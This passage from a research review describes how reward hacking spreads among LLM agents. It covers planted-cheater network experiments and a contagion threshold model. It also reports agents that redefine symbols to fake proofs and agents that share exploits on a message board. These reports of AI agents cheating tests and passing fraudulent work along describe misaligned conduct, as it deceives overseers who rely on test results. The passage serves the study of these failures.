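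Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may have causes other than seeing a neighbour cheat, since in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, with no cheat in view, while none did when the record was empty. The cheating did not carry over to the networks' second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

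A contagion model can still be useful for finding the threshold at which cheating takes off. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied chains in which each coding agent sees k earlier submissions that passed the tests. Suppose a small share x of these are cheats. About kx of the agents then see one. If θ is the chance that such an agent produces a cheat itself, and u is the chance that an agent passes without having seen one, the next share of cheats is roughly:

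x × kθ/u

With k = 5 and θ = 10%, cheating grows by a quarter at each step if u is 40%, but shrinks by more than a third if u is 80%. This fits Hu and colleagues' observation that honest solutions diluted the cheats when the tasks included easy ones, but on hard tasks cheating often persisted after the original cheater had left. However, their theorem assumes that θ stays fixed. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the code gained more persuasive justifications for the cheat as agents passed it along, and cheating increased.

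Contagion is harder to separate from selection outside planted experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, and a shared library automatically stored the fraudulent proofs where other agents would find them. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the exploits may have spread mainly among agents that were easy to persuade.

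### Constants that change with the model

A law can have different constants for different materials. Iron loses its magnetism at about 770°C and nickel at about 355°C, but physicists need to measure each metal only once. The corresponding constants for agents are much less stable. El and colleagues found that the total weight on a friendly contact ranged from 0.99 to 3.03 across models and types of question. They also tested a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rule predicted about 80% of the agents' next answers, by the same balanced score, but only after they refitted it.

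The chance of copying a cheat varies even more. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7, given ten examples, copied one kind of cheat in 85% of its submissions and another kind in 19%, while GPT-5.5 copied almost none of either. Vaid found the reverse, with GPT models copying more than Claude models, but tested different versions and a different kind of cheat. The prompt also affects how often agents cheat. When shown no cheat, 30 of 68 agents cheated if they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 if they weren't.

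Durupinar (2026) found in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* that alarm in a simulated crowd spread outwards and settled at a steady level, as some infections do, but the pattern depended on which language model the agents used. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies epidemic equations to agents' failures. It treats independent failures only as a baseline, because shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster.

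The constants carry over best when the model stays the same. El and colleagues' balanced scores changed by at most 2.4 points on random networks not used in the fitting. For GPT-4o-mini, the rule also predicted 85% to 98% of next answers on networks structured quite differently, though its accuracy over a whole run fell as low as 60%.
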